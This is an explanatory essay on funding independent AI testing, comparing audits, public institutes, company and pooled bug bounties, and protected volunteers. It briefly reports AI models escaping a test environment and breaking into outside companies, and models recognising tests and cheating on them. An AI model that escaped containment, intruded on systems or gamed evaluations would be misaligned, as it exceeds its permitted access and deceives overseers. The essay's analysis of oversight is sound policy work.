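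Lawmakers have begun to require outside checks on AI companies. An Illinois law of July 2026 requires large developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, but they hire the auditors themselves. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require assessments every six months by licensed verifiers.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) support the bill in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*. Freedman has a stake in the proposal because he runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes licensed verifiers. The two point out that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing. No independent body would have discovered these incidents if the companies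 had kept quiet. Freedman and Hadfield also hope that insurers, who now have no trusted outside assessment of AI risks, could use the verifiers' findings to charge careless companies more.

### Governments

Everyone benefits when a dangerous jailbreak is fixed, including people who paid nothing towards finding it. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and private buyers usually pay for too little of it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues for this reason that governments should fund tests of advanced AI, as they fund other scientific measurement, and that the law should protect this testing from the AI companies' influence.

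Britain has gone furthest in publicly funding this work. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after release. It studies how much they could help with cyberattacks, whether their safeguards prevent misuse, whether they can escape human control, and how they might manipulate people. The institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. By the summer of 2026 it had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT (2026), the government department that runs it. In October, the government promised it another £120 million, or about $161 million (Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

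The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a much smaller budget. It was $11.0 million in fiscal year 2026, and the administration requested $28.0 million for 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The money would pay for tests related to cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats, and for analysis of leading Chinese models. Other figures for the current budget range from $10 million (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026) to $15 million (the think tank IFP). At the October exchange rate, the British institute's £66 million is about $89 million, eight times NIST's figure for CAISI. Microsoft's record $20 million in bounty payments was also more than CAISI's budget.

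Taxpayers subsidise AI companies to some extent by paying for this work. When the British institute finds a universal jailbreak and tells the developer, the developer gets for free the kind of information for which Anthropic would pay a bounty hunter up to $35,000. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of flaws before release. Fifty flaws at Anthropic's top price would come to $1.75 million, about 2% of the institute's annual budget. That understates the subsidy, because a bounty leaves out the cost of failed searches. But taxpayers also benefit, since the institute tells ministers what the models can do and publishes research that anyone can use.

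Companies could repay the subsidy through compulsory fees. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their clinical trials, and the government still decides whether a drug is safe to sell. AI companies' contributions have so far been voluntary. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the British institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control, according to the government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The money is welcome, but it doesn't pay for testing OpenAI's products, and OpenAI could decline to give again.

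A government that buys AI products also has a reason to pay as a customer. In 2023, Congress told the Pentagon to develop a bug bounty for the AI models it was adopting. Klyman and colleagues wanted Congress to expand the bounty to cover unsafe behaviour by the models as well as security bugs. A large buyer can find out what it is getting and share the results with other customers, though it would concentrate on its own uses.

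Publicly funded testers don't depend on a company's fees, but they are exposed to politics. In September 2026, the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. It could do little in the meantime because British law gives it no power to demand a model.

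CAISI has even less protection. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) said that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. In August, the White House also finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but hadn't released it by September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Taxpayers can hardly judge whether they are subsidising companies if they cannot see what the testers do.

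A law could give a testing institute a fixed budget, a right of access and a duty to publish. Having institutes in several countries also helps, since one may keep working when another's government interferes. But as the British case shows, this works only if they don't all depend on the same few companies for access.

### Independent evaluators cannot keep up

More money would help public and private evaluators, but it would not solve all their problems. In July 2026, some evaluators told Axios that companies now gave them days instead of weeks to examine a model before release. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with a usage cap, so they run out of access before they finish. Large tests also use more and more computing power.

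Some of the materials are expensive too. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client had asked for a harder cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw might cost him $50,000 to $100,000 on the market, where he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, CAISI's whole annual budget would buy between 110 and 220 flaws.

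Such a test might not stay useful for long. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index warned that models were mastering tests within months that were meant to challenge them for years, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Chan said models have also become better at recognising tests and cheating on them, so evaluators must work out how a model would behave if it didn't know it was being tested.

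Governments also have trouble hiring people for this work. According to FedScoop, Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science official, told Congress that CAISI could use more resources but that the experts it needed could easily earn more in the private sector.

Companies could solve some of these problems cheaply by giving outsiders extra access, which requires computing power and perhaps a short delay. Outsiders can't buy that access if the company refuses. By Calabresi's reasoning, companies should supply access as well as money.

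### A bounty that all developers pay for

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a fund through which an independent organisation would pay testers with money from many companies. The fund would suit jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, since each of those companies benefits from the report. The organisation could also grade reports without worrying about any one company's reputation.

A voluntary fund would have trouble raising money. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five companies each gain 60 cents from every dollar the fund spends. Together they gain $3, so the dollar is well spent. But a company that contributes a dollar gets only 60 cents of that back, and it gains 60 cents from every dollar the others contribute whether it joins or not. Each company does best by letting the other four pay, and if they all reason this way, the fund raises nothing.

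The precedents differ in whether companies have to pay. American law requires public companies to pay fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which checks the work of auditors, and a company that refuses faces legal action. Clothing brands pay into the International Accord, a factory safety scheme, on a sliding scale, but only if they choose to sign. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts that Meta has removed or left up. Meta can't take the money back, but the board relies on Meta to add more. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a law that makes AI companies pay into a common fund.

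Equal contributions would be simplest, but they would favour the largest companies. If three companies earning $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion from AI split a $30 million fund equally, each would pay $10 million. If they paid in proportion to revenue, they would contribute $18 million, $9 million and $3 million. Revenue is only a rough guide to danger, and a company like Google might dispute how much of its income comes from AI. Kalkar and colleagues suggest fees that reflect how much evaluation each company's models need, with a sliding scale based on company size.

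A common fund can also reduce what a company pays for being careless. If five companies split a $35,000 reward equally, the one with the flaw pays only $7,000. The fund could add a surcharge for slow repairs, which a company could avoid by fixing flaws quickly. This would work better than charging for each flaw found, which would give companies a reason to obstruct testers or dispute their reports.

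Some companies would probably refuse to join a voluntary fund. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their own bounties, so they may not want to pay for them through a shared fund. A company with strong safeguards might object to paying for research that finds flaws in its competitors' products. Zhipu AI and other Chinese developers may be beyond the reach of an American law, and a developer that lets people download its models can't fix the copies they already have.

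A public rating might persuade some of them. Euro NCAP has published crash-test ratings since 1997, and car makers take part voluntarily because buyers care about good ratings, according to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*. But the companies with the worst safeguards would have the most reason to stay out, and chatbot buyers may care less about a stranger's risk of attack than car buyers do about their own safety.

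The fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would hire evaluators on contract instead of offering bounties, but many of its rules would suit a bounty too. Neither companies nor evaluators would run it. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests, and funders couldn't veto them. Grants would help new evaluators enter the field. A company could object to an evaluator for a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it couldn't choose a friendlier one. All four researchers belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and two also belong to the evaluation company Humane Intelligence. They may therefore gain from more spending on evaluation, although their proposal bars evaluators from controlling the money.

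### Volunteers

Volunteers choose their own targets, and they differ more from one another than a company's staff do. If a company hired them all, it would decide what they tested and could require them to keep quiet. Their independence is worth preserving, but that doesn't mean they should bear all the costs themselves. The free-labour argument is strongest when a company asks for careful reports and offers nothing for them. Unpaid testing also favours people with spare time and money, and dull or distressing subjects get tested only if a volunteer happens to care about them.

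A company or a common fund could reward useful reports after receiving them, without a contract beforehand. This would influence what volunteers choose to test less than an advertised prize would, though they would soon learn which kinds of report earned money. Either could also give volunteers free access to models. The EU's Code of Practice already promises free access to evaluators the companies select, but this leaves out the volunteers who need it most, because no company would think of selecting them.

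Legal protection costs even less, because a company can promise not to sue or ban careful testers without paying them. The promise also doesn't make them employees, since they still choose their own hours and targets.

Protection alone would not produce steady coverage. Volunteers might ignore an unfashionable product for months, and a company that relied on them could not ask them for more effort. They work best alongside people whose job is to test what volunteers leave out.

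### One flaw under four designs

Suppose a single jailbreak gets dangerous biological information out of models made by three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Twenty testers are available, and each would need to search for 50 hours. Ana would find the jailbreak, Ben would find the same one a week later, and the other 18 would find nothing. In the three designs that pay testers, the budget is $30,000.

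Under a **company bounty**, Alder offers the whole $30,000 to the first person to find a jailbreak, under an NDA. All 20 search, and Ana wins. Ben gets nothing because his report is a duplicate. Alder repairs its own model, but Birch and Cedar learn of the jailbreak only if Alder tells them or allows Ana to. Their models may stay vulnerable even though Ana has already done the work that would protect them.

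**Under a retainer**, Alder hires ten of the testers at $60 an hour. Each earns $3,000 whether she finds anything or not, and the other ten do no work. If Alder chooses at random, there is a 24% chance that it hires neither Ana nor Ben and the jailbreak stays unfixed at every company. Alder can improve the odds by choosing well. If a tester finds the jailbreak, Alder still hears of it first, unless the contract requires testers to warn the other companies too.

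In a **pooled bounty**, the three companies each put $10,000 into a fund. The fund pays Ana $25,000 and Ben $5,000, because his report helps confirm hers. It tells all three companies about the flaw on the same day, and one team of experts does the main checking instead of three. If Cedar refuses to join, Alder and Birch must pay $15,000 each. The fund should still warn Cedar, since the likely victims had no say in Cedar's decision, but Cedar then gets the report without paying.

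**Volunteers with legal protection** work without any promise of pay. Ana can report what she finds to all three companies, and publish a safe summary once they have had time to fix it, without risking a lawsuit or a ban. If all 20 testers searched for the full 50 hours, they would give away work worth $60,000 at the retainer's rate. Most people can't afford to work that long unpaid. If only five of them searched, chosen at random, the chance that they included Ana or Ben would be about 45%.

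| Design | Who pays for the search | Who is told | Who works unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company bounty | Alder, $30,000 | Alder; the others only with its permission | Ben and the 18 who find nothing |
| Retainer | Alder, $30,000 | Alder, and the others if the contract says so | Nobody Alder hires |
| Pooled bounty | All three companies, $10,000 each | All three at once | The 18 who find nothing |
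| Volunteers with legal protection | The volunteers, with their time | Whomever Ana tells; she is free to tell all three | Every volunteer, unless someone rewards them later |

The pooled bounty is the best design for warning everyone affected, and the retainer is the only one that pays for failed searches. A fund could combine the two by keeping some testers on retainer and spending the rest of its money on rewards, including for volunteers who never applied to it. Under every design, each company still has to repair its own model. If nobody finds the jailbreak, the victims bear the loss unless a court makes one of the companies compensate them.
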